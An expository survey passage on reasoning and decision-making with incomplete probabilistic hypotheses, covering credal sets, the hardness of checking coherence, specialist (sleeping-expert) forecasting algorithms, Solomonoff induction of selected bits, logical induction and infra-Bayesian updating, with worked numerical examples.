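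This last difficulty depends partly on her rule for choosing. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that a credal set by itself gives neither a single ranking of actions nor a single value for a piece of information. Someone who ranks actions by their worst expected payoff may value the same information differently from someone who minimises the greatest possible regret. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some models dilation persists however much data arrives.

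Other updating rules have problems too. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares several and finds that they can produce dilation, a sure loss, or *contraction*, in which the range narrows whatever the person learns. Contraction is as odd as dilation, since the person could apparently narrow the range without waiting for the answer. Member-by-member updating avoids contraction because each member's current probability is an average of its possible later ones. *Judicious Judgment* argues that choosing a rule means assuming something about how information came to be missing, much as the right answer in the three-prisoners puzzle depends on how the jailer chooses a name. In *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) study the same narrowing, which they call constriction, and show that it can happen even without new evidence.

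Member-by-member updating has a second well-known fault, which *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls *belief inertia*. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and a reasoner's set of credences in the second hypothesis includes every value strictly between 0 and 1. Ten heads in a row favour that hypothesis by a factor of 357, but the range doesn't change, because some members of the set started arbitrarily close to 0. If the range had instead been 1% to 99%, the same ten heads would have raised its lower end to 78%. A reasoner who updates this way therefore can't learn from a starting point of complete ignorance.

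### The cost of checking coherence

The commuter could check her two probabilities with a little algebra, but the check can become very hard with more propositions and more logical connections between them. George Boole raised the problem in 1854, and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson brought it into AI research in 1986. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that the problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is NP-hard but every coherent assignment has a short proof of its coherence.

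The short proof is a distribution that uses very few worlds. If any distribution agrees with the probabilities given to m statements, then so does one that uses at most m + 1 worlds. The commuter has two statements, so three worlds are enough: a 30% chance of rain and a late train, a 40% chance of rain and a punctual train, and a 30% chance of dry weather and a late train. Twenty statements about a hundred propositions need at most 21 of the 2¹⁰⁰ worlds. Finding the right 21 is difficult, but anyone who has them can quickly check that the probabilities add up correctly.

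Checking coherence is NP-hard because the switch puzzle is a special case of it. If a reasoner gives every rule a probability of 1, the assignment is coherent exactly when some setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also prove that checking coherence is NP-complete even when every rule concerns at most two switches, a restriction that makes the ordinary puzzle easy.

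The proof encodes a colouring problem that amounts to fitting exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. Each exam has three propositions, one for each slot, and each proposition gets a probability of 1/3. The reasoner is also certain that no exam is in two slots and that no two exams with a student in common share a slot. Each of these certainties involves only two propositions, as in "history isn't on Monday or physics isn't on Monday". Since the three probabilities for an exam add up to 1 and no two of its propositions can be true together, every world with a positive probability puts each exam in exactly one slot and so gives a workable timetable. Conversely, rotating the slots of a workable timetable gives two more, and assigning each of the three a probability of 1/3 produces the required probabilities. So the assignment is coherent if and only if a workable timetable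 exists.

Assigning probabilities to fewer propositions therefore doesn't always make reasoning easier. A tree-shaped Bayesian network gives every world a probability, yet it is automatically coherent and quick to calculate with. Checking whether a much shorter list of probabilities for scattered statements is coherent may take an impractically long search. Finding the bounds that such a list puts on the probability of a further statement is also hard, because a method for finding them would reveal whether the list was coherent.

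Checking coherence is hard because propositions can be logically connected. If they are logically unrelated, as rain and lateness are, any probabilities between 0 and 1 are coherent, because a distribution that makes the propositions independent will match them. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast method for statements about at most two propositions each, if the links between propositions never form a loop. More elaborate judgements can be harder still to check. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), checking becomes PSPACE-complete when a single constraint can combine different conditional probabilities, as in "the train is twice as likely to be late if it rains as if it doesn't".

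### Weak statements in more contexts

Partial assignments may still be easier to build and maintain. Wellman and Heckerman (1987), in *The Role of Calculi in Uncertain Reasoning*, made this argument about AI systems when researchers were building medical programs from experts' knowledge. One program, NESTOR, dealt with high blood calcium, and a model based on part of it gave coma a prior probability of 5%. This is far too high for the general public, though it may have been right for patients whose doctors had ordered calcium tests. The program didn't specify which population the number was for. If engineers wanted to add knowledge about other blood salts from a second program, they couldn't tell which of the old numbers would still be correct.

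Wellman and Heckerman concluded that incomplete models are more *modular*, meaning that people can move parts of them between programs or change one part without redoing the rest. They reasoned that weak statements are true in more contexts than strong ones. "The probability of coma is at most 10%" is true of both the patients and the public, whereas "the probability of coma is 5%" is true only of the patients. They also observed that combining complete models can produce an incomplete one. For example, the commuter's forecast covers the weather and the railway's records cover the trains, but neither covers how the two are related, so an engineer who insisted on a complete model would have to invent that relationship.

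They admitted that these benefits are hard to measure, and they had no experiment comparing the two kinds of program. They also acknowledged that incomplete models may not determine what to do. The first remedy they review is to fill the gaps, usually by choosing the distribution with the greatest *entropy*, the one as spread out as the constraints allow. The commuter would then treat rain and lateness as independent, so on a rainy morning she would still give a late train a probability of 60% and buy the 50-cent ticket. Another remedy is to guard against the worst case, so she would use 43% and refuse the ticket. Or she could look up how often the train has been late on rainy days.

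## Learning from hypotheses that predict only part of the data

The commuter could learn from her records how rain affects the trains. We can also learn from data how far to trust a hypothesis that predicts only some events, even if nobody ever adds predictions for the others. Under the repetition rule from earlier, every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, as in 00 11 11 00 11. Someone who watches such a sequence for long enough should come to expect the repeats, whatever produces the odd-numbered bits.

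Ordinary conditioning doesn't apply here, because the rule assigns no probabilities to the odd bits and so has no likelihood. Ignoring the gaps doesn't work either. Suppose hypothesis A gives every bit a 50% chance of being 1, while hypothesis B gives each even bit a 90% chance of repeating the bit before it and makes no forecast for odd bits. If a missing forecast counted as a likelihood of 1, B would gain a factor of 2 on A at every odd bit. B would overtake A even if the even bits came from a fair coin, because its gains on the odd bits would outweigh its losses on the even ones.

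### Specialists

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues give an algorithm for hypotheses that sometimes abstain, which they call *specialists* (other researchers call them "sleeping experts"). A specialist is awake when it makes a forecast and asleep when it doesn't. In each round, the algorithm forecasts with the weighted average of the awake specialists' forecasts. After seeing the outcome, it applies Bayes' rule to the awake specialists only, then rescales their weights to keep their total the same. The sleeping specialists' weights don't change.

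If A and B start with equal weights and the first two even bits are repeats, the calculation runs as follows:

| Bit | Awake | Forecast for the actual bit | Weight of A afterwards | Weight of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 (repeats bit 1) | A and B | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 3 | A | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 4 (repeats bit 3) | A and B | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The odd-numbered bits don't change the weights, because A is the only specialist awake for them and each update preserves the total weight of the awake specialists. After ten repeats, B has a weight of 0.997 and the forecast for the next repeat is almost exactly 90%.

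The rule about totals matters when there are more specialists. Suppose a third specialist, C, forecasts only odd bits, and all three have weight 1/3 when bit 2 arrives. After the repeat, A has 0.24 and B has 0.43, which still add up to 2/3, and C keeps its 1/3 because it made no forecast for bit 2.

The algorithm's *regret* relative to a specialist is the algorithm's total penalty minus the specialist's, counting only the rounds when that specialist was awake. Under the logarithmic score, the algorithm guarantees that this regret is at most ln(1/w), where w is the specialist's initial weight.

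The proof uses the rule for updating B's weight. Whenever B is awake, the algorithm multiplies B's weight by the ratio of B's forecast for the actual bit to the algorithm's own forecast for that bit. In the table, B's weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.70 and then by a factor of 0.9/0.76. The logarithm of each factor equals the algorithm's penalty minus B's in that round. Since B's weight starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1, these differences can never add up to more than ln 2, or 0.69. After the two repeats, they add up to 0.42. With N equally weighted specialists, the limit is ln N, which is only 13.8 for a million specialists.

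This bound holds for every sequence, even if an opponent chooses the odd bits and decides which specialists are awake. None of the specialists has to be true. But the algorithm is only guaranteed to do about as well as its specialists, so if they all forecast badly, it may too.

Freund and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to compare the algorithm with the best specialist overall, since there may be no specialist that is always awake. They compare it with weighted combinations instead. For any weights uᵢ that add up to 1,

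Σ uᵢ × (regret relative to specialist i) ≤ Σ uᵢ × ln(uᵢ/wᵢ)

Suppose B and C are two of 100 equally weighted specialists, and exactly one of them predicts each bit. Giving each a weight of 1/2 in the formula shows that the algorithm's total penalty exceeds their combined penalty by at most 2 ln 50, or about 7.8.

Specialists suit problems where most clues are irrelevant most of the time. Freund and colleagues describe a program that sorts news articles into categories, with one specialist for each word. There may be 100,000 specialists, but only those whose words appear in the article are awake. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applies the method to combining temperature predictions, where the best source changes over time.

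Breaking complete hypotheses into specialists can also make a hard calculation easy. *Putting Bayes to sleep*, by Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, considers data that a few models from a large collection predict well in turn. Model 3 might do best for a while, then model 9, then model 7, and then model 3 again. A Bayesian could treat each possible schedule of models as a complete hypothesis, but computing the resulting forecasts is NP-hard. The paper instead uses specialists that each consist of one model and a set of times when it is awake. These times don't have to fit together into a schedule. With a suitable prior, the algorithm needs only two weights per model, and the time for each forecast is proportional to the number of models. Its regret is somewhat larger, because each change of model adds to the regret twice, once for the old specialist falling asleep and once for the new one waking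 up.

### Abstaining as agreement

The specialist algorithm is equivalent to ordinary conditioning on a modified set of hypotheses. Koolen and colleagues explain this with an idea they credit to Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, which is to assign each sleeping specialist the forecast of the whole mixture. This sounds circular, because the mixture is an average that includes the sleeping specialists. But the circle has a unique solution. Let q be the mixture's forecast, W the total weight of the awake specialists, and a their average forecast. Then

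q = W × a + (1 − W) × q

and so q = a. The mixture's forecast is the average of the awake specialists, just as in the algorithm.

B is now a complete hypothesis that gives a repeat a 90% probability on even bits and uses the mixture's probabilities on odd bits. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave the actual bit, divided by the probability the mixture gave that bit. For a sleeping specialist, the two probabilities are equal, so its weight doesn't change. Koolen and colleagues compare this to an election, in which people who abstain in effect endorse the choice of those who vote.

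The completed version of B is a device for calculation, and its forecasts for odd bits depend on which other hypotheses are on the list. The weights also don't measure how likely each specialist is to be right. B and C could both be right, since they concern different bits. A's weight would then shrink towards zero and B and C would share the total, so each might end up with a weight near 1/2, however strong the evidence for it.

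### Whether Solomonoff's mixture learns the rule

If the odd bits follow no computable pattern, the usual guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture doesn't apply, because every hypothesis in the mixture may be false. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether the mixture still learns the rule. They observed that any child would learn it, and that experts had failed for six years to determine whether the mixture does.

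The motivation came from practical problems such as training a program to recognise printed characters from a series of images, each followed by the correct character. A fairly simple rule may determine the character from the image even if no computable rule determines which images appear. The images correspond to the odd bits and the characters to the even bits.

The answer depends on how Solomonoff's mixture M treats programs that print a string and then stop, or run forever without printing anything else. These programs contribute to the probability of the string but not to that of either continuation, so M's forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. If M gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, the other 0.3 belongs to programs that never print another bit. Solomonoff also defined a *normalised* version, which divides each forecast by their total and here gives 0.86 to a 1 and 0.14 to a 0.

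Lattimore and colleagues prove that the unnormalised version can fail by constructing a sequence that obeys the repetition rule but on which M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The construction begins with a procedure that approximates M from below. Whenever one continuation of the current string reaches a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the procedure appends the other bit. Each such step discards at least 2⁻ⁿ of the total weight, so there can be at most 2ⁿ steps. The procedure then stops at a string whose two continuations each have a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ.

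The string itself has a much higher probability, because a short program can run the procedure, print the string, and then wait forever for a next step. M therefore gives nearly all its weight to the sequence ending there. Joining many such strings and doubling every bit produces the required sequence. The failure is fairly mild, since the missing probability goes to the sequence ending and not to the wrong bit. Someone who always guessed the bit to which M gives the higher probability would eventually get every even bit right.

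The normalised version's forecasts for the even bits approach certainty in the correct value on every sequence that obeys the rule. Lattimore and colleagues prove the same for any computable rule that either predicts the next bit or abstains, as long as it makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are correct.

The proof concerns programs whose output breaks the rule. Because the rule is computable, a machine can detect the first violation and cut the output off there. This turns these programs into ones that print a single finite string and stop. The share of M's weight that such programs account for goes to zero as the string gets longer. For this last step, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished result they knew from private correspondence. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence. It covers only rules that are never wrong, so it doesn't apply to a rule like B's, under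 which a repeat has a 90% chance.

### How large the errors can be

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of the unpublished result. They use a different method to bound the errors, and the bounds imply convergence for the repetition rule and similar rules. They measure the error on a bit by the probability that the normalised mixture assigns to the wrong value.

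For repeated bits, they prove that the total error on the even bits can be infinite, though it grows very slowly. Their lower bound for the first N bits is proportional to log N / log log N, which rises from about 5 to about 8 as N goes from a million to a trillion. Their upper bound grows only a little faster than the square of log N.

Errors can shrink to zero and still have an infinite total. For example, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, although the squares of these numbers add up to about 0.64. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that if each error is raised to the same fixed power above 1, the sum of the results is always finite. Such a bound limits the number of large errors. If the squares add up to at most S, the error can exceed 10% at most 100 × S times.

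An infinite total error does affect forecasts about the whole future. Suppose we start at some late point and multiply the probabilities that the mixture gives to each correct even bit as the odd bits arrive. If the total error is infinite, this product is zero no matter how late we start.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with two people who wonder whether the sun will always rise. The first sees only a long run of sunrises and some random information, and becomes confident that the run will never end. The second also has a black box that produces extra bits every day, with no claimed connection to the sun. For some sequences of bits, the second person's doubt about the next sunrise shrinks to zero, yet this person can still strongly expect the sun to fail to rise one day. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that such a sequence must be uncomputable and that any computable random process produces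 one with probability zero.

The bounds also depend on k, the length of the shortest program for the rule. The general bound on the sum of squared errors is proportional to k⁴ × 2²ᵏ, so doubling k from 100 to 200 bits multiplies the bound by more than 2²⁰⁰. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the true errors can be this large. In *online classification*, inputs and labels alternate, and the rule determines each label from its input. If the rule's program meets a fixed computable time limit, the bound for online classification is proportional to k³ × (log k)⁴, and the same doubling multiplies it by only about 14.

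Classification is easier because all the candidate rules predict at the same places, namely the labels. At each label, the rules that have been correct so far divide into those that predict 0 and those that predict 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov build a composite rule that always follows the larger group. Whenever the true rule is in the smaller group, at most half of the candidates remain. Starting from about 2ᵏ candidates, this can happen only about k times, so k composite rules can replace 2ᵏ separate ones. This argument fails for general patterns, because one rule may predict where another abstains.

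One example of classification is telling black-and-white films from colour films. A fairly short program could do it, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complicated. The standard guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture depends on the combined complexity of the classifier and the distribution, so it is weak here even though the classifier is simple.

The total error can also be infinite in classification, even if every label is 0, because the inputs are forecast as well as the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe a variant of Solomonoff's mixture that takes the inputs as given, and prove that its total error on the labels is at most about k ln 2, which is the specialists' bound for an initial weight of 2⁻ᵏ. In both cases, a hypothesis that doesn't predict the inputs keeps the same weight when they arrive. But one must specify in advance which bits the variant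 should forecast, whereas the normalised mixture can learn that the even bits are the predictable ones.

### Reflective oracles

Another remedy is to complete the repetition rule as we completed B, using Solomonoff's own forecasts for the odd bits. If this completed rule were one of the hypotheses in the mixture, dominance would limit the total error on the even bits. But no program can compute Solomonoff's forecasts, so the remedy requires a class of hypotheses that can use the forecasts of their own mixture.

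A *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than 50%?", makes this possible. The programs may themselves consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

The random answers resolve the self-prediction paradox just as the fair coin did earlier. If a program asks the oracle this question about itself, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no, the oracle can answer yes half the time. For programs that may never produce an output, the oracle also divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so there is no need to normalise.

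Kusum studies a version of Solomonoff's mixture whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. These programs can calculate the mixture's forecasts to any accuracy, so the class includes the completed repetition rule. The rule gives every repeat a probability of 1 and agrees with the mixture on every odd bit, so the odd bits cancel out when we compare the two. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, Kusum's comparison implies that the mixture's total error on the even bits is at most 100 ln 2 (about 69) plus a constant. For the ordinary mixture, the total could be infinite.

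Kusum's main theorem about incomplete models covers all computable *interval constraints*, which set a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. For the repetition rule, both limits equal the previous bit at even positions, and the limits are 0 and 1 at odd positions. A looser rule might require only that each repeat have a probability of at least 80%.

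If the process that generates the data satisfies the constraints, the mixture's forecasts converge to the permitted intervals with probability 1. Kusum also bounds the errors along the way. Let d be the distance from a forecast to its permitted interval, and K the length of the shortest description of the limits. Then

expected sum of d² ≤ (K + C) × ln 2 / 2

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. Leaving C aside, a rule that takes 100 bits to describe has a bound of about 35. The forecast should then be more than ten percentage points outside its interval on at most about 3,500 occasions, on average.

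The proof uses the same substitution. The comparison hypothesis copies the mixture's forecast if that forecast is inside the interval, and otherwise uses the nearest endpoint. For example, if the mixture gives a repeat 60% and the rule requires at least 80%, the comparison hypothesis gives it 80%. The true probability is also at least 80%, so the comparison hypothesis has a lower expected penalty than the mixture. Dominance limits how much lower its total penalty can be, which limits how far and how often the mixture's forecasts can fall outside the intervals.

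Since the constraints can be probabilities, this result answers a question that Lattimore and colleagues left open, but only for the reflective version. Kusum's paper does not resolve whether the ordinary normalised mixture learns rules that involve chance. Kusum also extends the theorem to events that depend on the next m bits, with a bound roughly m times as large.

The forecasts are also *calibrated* on every sequence, including those that satisfy none of the constraints. This means that if the forecasts keep falling in a range such as 60% to 70%, the proportion of 1s on those occasions eventually gets arbitrarily close to that range. (The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the edges of the range.) Unlike the bound on squared errors, this result holds only in the limit.

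Mathematicians have proved that reflective oracles exist, and a computer can approximate at least some of them ever more closely. But no general method can determine how close the approximation is, so Kusum's theorem doesn't provide a practical forecasting method.

### Forecasts as market prices

One can also think of the specialists' weights as money. At the first even bit, B has 50 cents and stakes 45 cents on a repeat and 5 cents against it. The mixture's forecast of 70% sets the odds, so each cent staked on a repeat pays 1/0.7 cents if the repeat occurs. B then has 45/0.7, or about 64 cents, which matches its new weight of 0.64. A sleeping specialist doesn't bet, so it keeps its money.

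Market methods let the bettors use other strategies too, and set the forecast at a price where they can't profit as a group. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the next bit is 1, and the number of tickets the bettors want changes continuously with the price. If they still want to buy at $1, the forecaster sets the price at $1, where buyers can't gain. If they want to sell even at zero, the forecaster sets the price at zero. Otherwise, purchases and sales balance at some price in between, and the group gains nothing whatever the bit is.

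Chernov and Vovk use this approach, called *defensive forecasting*, to obtain the same limit of ln N for specialists and to handle experts who prefer different scoring rules. With 100 experts, for example, one sequence of forecasts can keep the regret relative to every expert below 5.3 under the logarithmic score and below 2.7 under the squared error. For the logarithmic score alone, the limit would be 4.6. These bounds hold after any number of rounds.

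In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, a theory that applies the market idea to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. The reasoner's probabilities are prices, and the traders are computer programs. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A *logical inductor* sets its prices so that no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit the market.

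Traders can specialize narrowly. One might trade only on the digits of π. Another might look for pairs of statements where the first implies the second, and sell the first and buy the second whenever the first has the higher price. If sizeable price gaps kept recurring, this trader could make unlimited profits. The prices therefore become coherent in the limit, but they may be incoherent on any particular day, and the theory gives no practical bound on how long the errors last.

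Kosoy adapted this method to sequences of observations. Each incomplete model has its own set of gamblers, whose bets are profitable on average under every distribution in the model. For the repetition rule, a gambler might buy a ticket on a repeat whenever it costs less than 90 cents, gaining more than 10 cents each time the rule holds. The forecaster sets prices so that the gamblers make no profit as a group, and the other gamblers can lose only limited amounts, so this gambler can win only a limited amount. If this gambler could win at most $5, the price would be below 90 cents fewer than 50 times.

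Kosoy's theorem shows that, under mild technical conditions, every finite or countably infinite collection of incomplete models has a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to every model in the collection that the true process satisfies. This holds even if the process is more complex than the forecaster and an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses whatever the models leave open.

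The theorem covers hypotheses that partly predict an observation, as well as those that abstain at certain times. For instance, if each observation is a number from 0 to 3, an incomplete model might predict only that the next number is odd. In another of Kosoy's examples, there are three possible observations, and the model predicts only that each has a probability of at least 10%. This model fits any process seen through a faulty sensor that shows a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

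Kosoy's forecasts also extend beyond the next observation. In the repetition example, the probability that the rule will hold ten pairs from now converges to 1, as it does for any other fixed number of pairs. But the measure of convergence gives less weight to the distant future, so convergence doesn't guarantee confidence that the rule will hold forever. A Bayesian who has learned a true complete hypothesis has a stronger guarantee that covers forecasts arbitrarily far ahead.

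Kosoy's guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices exist, but Kosoy doesn't consider how much computation it takes to find them. Kusum's theorem covers a narrower class of models but gives an explicit bound on the errors.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

A hypothesis can also recommend actions in some situations and not in others. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. It can abstain by promising 0, because the agent never needs to test a hypothesis in a round where it promises 0.

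The theory requires two things of an agent that estimates its own reward in each round. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must have good evidence against that hypothesis. To get this evidence, the agent must keep taking the actions that the hypothesis recommends, and the resulting rewards must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

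Suppose a sequence obeys the repetition rule, and before each bit the agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or guess the bit, which earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. One hypothesis recommends guessing a repeat on even bits and promises a reward of 1 on those bits and 0 on odd bits. Another always recommends the guaranteed reward and promises 0.6. Following either hypothesis's recommendations never earns less than it promises, so the agent can have no evidence against them. The agent's estimate of its reward must therefore be at least 1 on even bits and at least 0.6 on odd bits, with finitely many exceptions. Since it can't overestimate its rewards in the long run, its average reward must eventually be at least 0.8, or very close to it. This holds even if the odd bits are completely unpredictable.

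An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, which can't exceed the balance of its account. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid, and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, so it has a negligible effect on the agent's average reward. But each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so one that has failed in the past can always accumulate enough for another trial.

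Oesterheld and colleagues designed the theory for problems that an agent can't solve by calculation. For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between a known payment and a bet on a remote binary digit of π. If the agent can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to bet when the payment is below 0.5 and to take the payment when it is above 0.5. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, the agent doesn't have to know the digits.

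The theory also deals with a version of the self-prediction paradox. One option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew what it was going to choose would always prefer the other option. The theory counts only the rewards that the agent receives. The second option always pays 0 when the agent takes it, while a hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct. The agent therefore learns to take the first option almost every time. Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities instead, but found that this raises difficulties about what the options not chosen would have paid.

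If the agent considers every hypothesis that can be computed within a certain time limit, it needs slightly more time than that to run. All of its guarantees concern averages as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so it could choose badly for the first million rounds and still meet both requirements.

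## Infra-Bayesian updating on sets of distributions

An agent can also choose actions directly from an incomplete hypothesis. Suppose it knows that the repetition rule holds in the guessing game described earlier, where it can guess each bit or take a guaranteed 0.6. On odd bits, any single guess might be wrong, and even guessing at random earns only 0.5 on average. An agent that judges each option by its worst expected reward therefore guesses a repeat on even bits and takes the 0.6 on odd bits.

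Economists call this way of choosing *maximin expected utility*. Given a credal set C, the agent picks the option a that maximises

min E_P[u(a)], taken over every distribution P in C

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in 1989. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built on it in *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of agents that learn as they act. They wanted guarantees that hold even when none of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment completely. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy compares the rule to imagining that an adversary picks a distribution from the set. Appel, writing as Diffractor, names this adversary Murphy in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

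The rule fits some choices that no single prior can explain. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes an experiment with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on either colour more if the ball comes from the first urn. With a single prior and utility proportional to money, the bets on red and black from each urn must be worth $100 in total, so they can't both be worth less for the second urn. But someone who thinks the chance of red in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60% will value each bet at its worst case, $40. Kosoy notes that the adversary is only a mathematical way to represent aversion to risks that people can't quantify.

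### How the plan reverses

The rule causes problems when evidence arrives. Another urn, of the kind Daniel Ellsberg made famous, holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Before someone draws a ball, a player chooses between two tickets. One pays $1 if the ball is black or yellow, and the other pays $1 if it is red or yellow. The black-or-yellow ticket is worth 2/3 of a dollar whatever the proportions are. The red-or-yellow ticket might be worth only 1/3 of a dollar, because there might be no yellow balls. A player who follows the rule therefore takes the black-or-yellow ticket.

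Now the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, and gets a chance to swap tickets. Let p be the prior probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Conditioning each member of the credal set separately gives

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + p)

P(black | not yellow) = p / (1/3 + p)

The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of black from 0 to 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the player wants to swap and would pay 10 cents to do so. But a policy of paying to swap whenever the ball isn't yellow guarantees an expected payoff of only 23 cents, compared with 67 cents for keeping the first ticket.

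*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) also uses an Ellsberg urn to illustrate this failure, which economists call *dynamic inconsistency*. The player chooses the best plan, then abandons it even though nothing unexpected has happened.

The reversal happens because the update discards part of each distribution. After the report, the worst case for the black-or-yellow ticket is that there are no black balls. But in that case there are 60 yellow ones, so before the report the ticket had a 2/3 chance of paying on yellow. Someone who conditions each distribution separately no longer counts that chance in the ticket's favor.

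### Recording what was at stake

Infra-Bayesianism fixes the update by keeping a *measure* and a constant for each distribution. A measure is like a probability distribution, but its weights needn't add up to 1. The constant is the expected payoff from the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. In the urn example, the report that the ball isn't yellow removes yellow from the measure but leaves the probabilities of red and black unchanged. The constant is the probability of yellow times the $1 that either ticket would have paid on yellow.

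The two extreme cases are enough, since every other proportion gives values in between:

| | No black balls | No yellow balls |
|---|---|---|
| Measure after the report | red 1/3, black 0 | red 1/3, black 2/3 |
| Constant | 2/3 | 0 |
| Value of betting on black | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 |
| Value of betting on red | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 |

Black is worth 2/3 in both cases, while red may be worth only 1/3. The tickets had these same values before the draw, so the player keeps the black-or-yellow ticket.

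The update needs both the unscaled measures and the constants. adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, points out that rescaling every distribution separately also loses information about which of them predicted the evidence better. "Not yellow" had a probability of 1/3 if there are no black balls and 1 if there are no yellow ones, and the unscaled measures preserve this difference. Without the constants, however, black would have a worst case of 0 and red a worst case of 1/3, so the player would still swap.

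The constants can matter even when every hypothesis gives the evidence the same probability. In an example from Diffractor, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". Under one hypothesis, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the other, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", since that earns more under the first hypothesis and the same under the second.

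Suppose the coin lands heads. Counting only the heads branch, the two answers are equally good, because each earns 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. The update also counts the tails branch, which contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the agent's expected reward under the first hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the second. Adding these constants to the heads-branch reward, which is also weighted by 0.5, makes "heads" worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.25 under the second, and "tails" worth 0.5 and 0.75. "Tails" therefore has the better worst case. The agent can do better still by saying "tails" three quarters of the time at random, which gives it 0.625 under both hypotheses.

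### Infradistributions and the update rule

In general, each element is a pair (m, c) of a measure and a constant. The pair assigns an option f the value m(f) + c, where m(f) is the sum of f's payoffs, each multiplied by its weight under m. An *infradistribution* is a set of such pairs that meets some technical conditions. The value it assigns to f is the lowest value assigned by any pair in the set. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every measure adds up to 1 and every constant is 0.

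Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the update in two steps. Suppose the agent learns E, and its plan would have earned g(w) in each world w outside E. Every pair then changes as follows:

(m, c) → (m restricted to E, c + Σ m(w) × g(w))

The sum covers the worlds outside E. The agent then shifts and rescales all the values, without changing the ranking of options, so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. The values in the urn example already meet this condition.

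Dynamic consistency follows almost immediately. Before the update, a plan's value under each distribution is the sum of its value inside E and its value outside E. The update moves the value outside E into the constant, which leaves the sum unchanged. If two plans differ only inside E, each therefore has the same worst case after the update as before, apart from the rescaling.

With only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule, and the constant is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. When Aryal and colleagues gave their program a single distribution, it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian one. With several distributions, the constants can differ and change which distribution is worst for an option.

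Kosoy has acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. In their version, a person who learns E prefers one act to another if they would have preferred it beforehand, assuming that both acts had the same consequences if E did not occur. Kosoy sees the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as combining such rules with the theory of learning from rewards.

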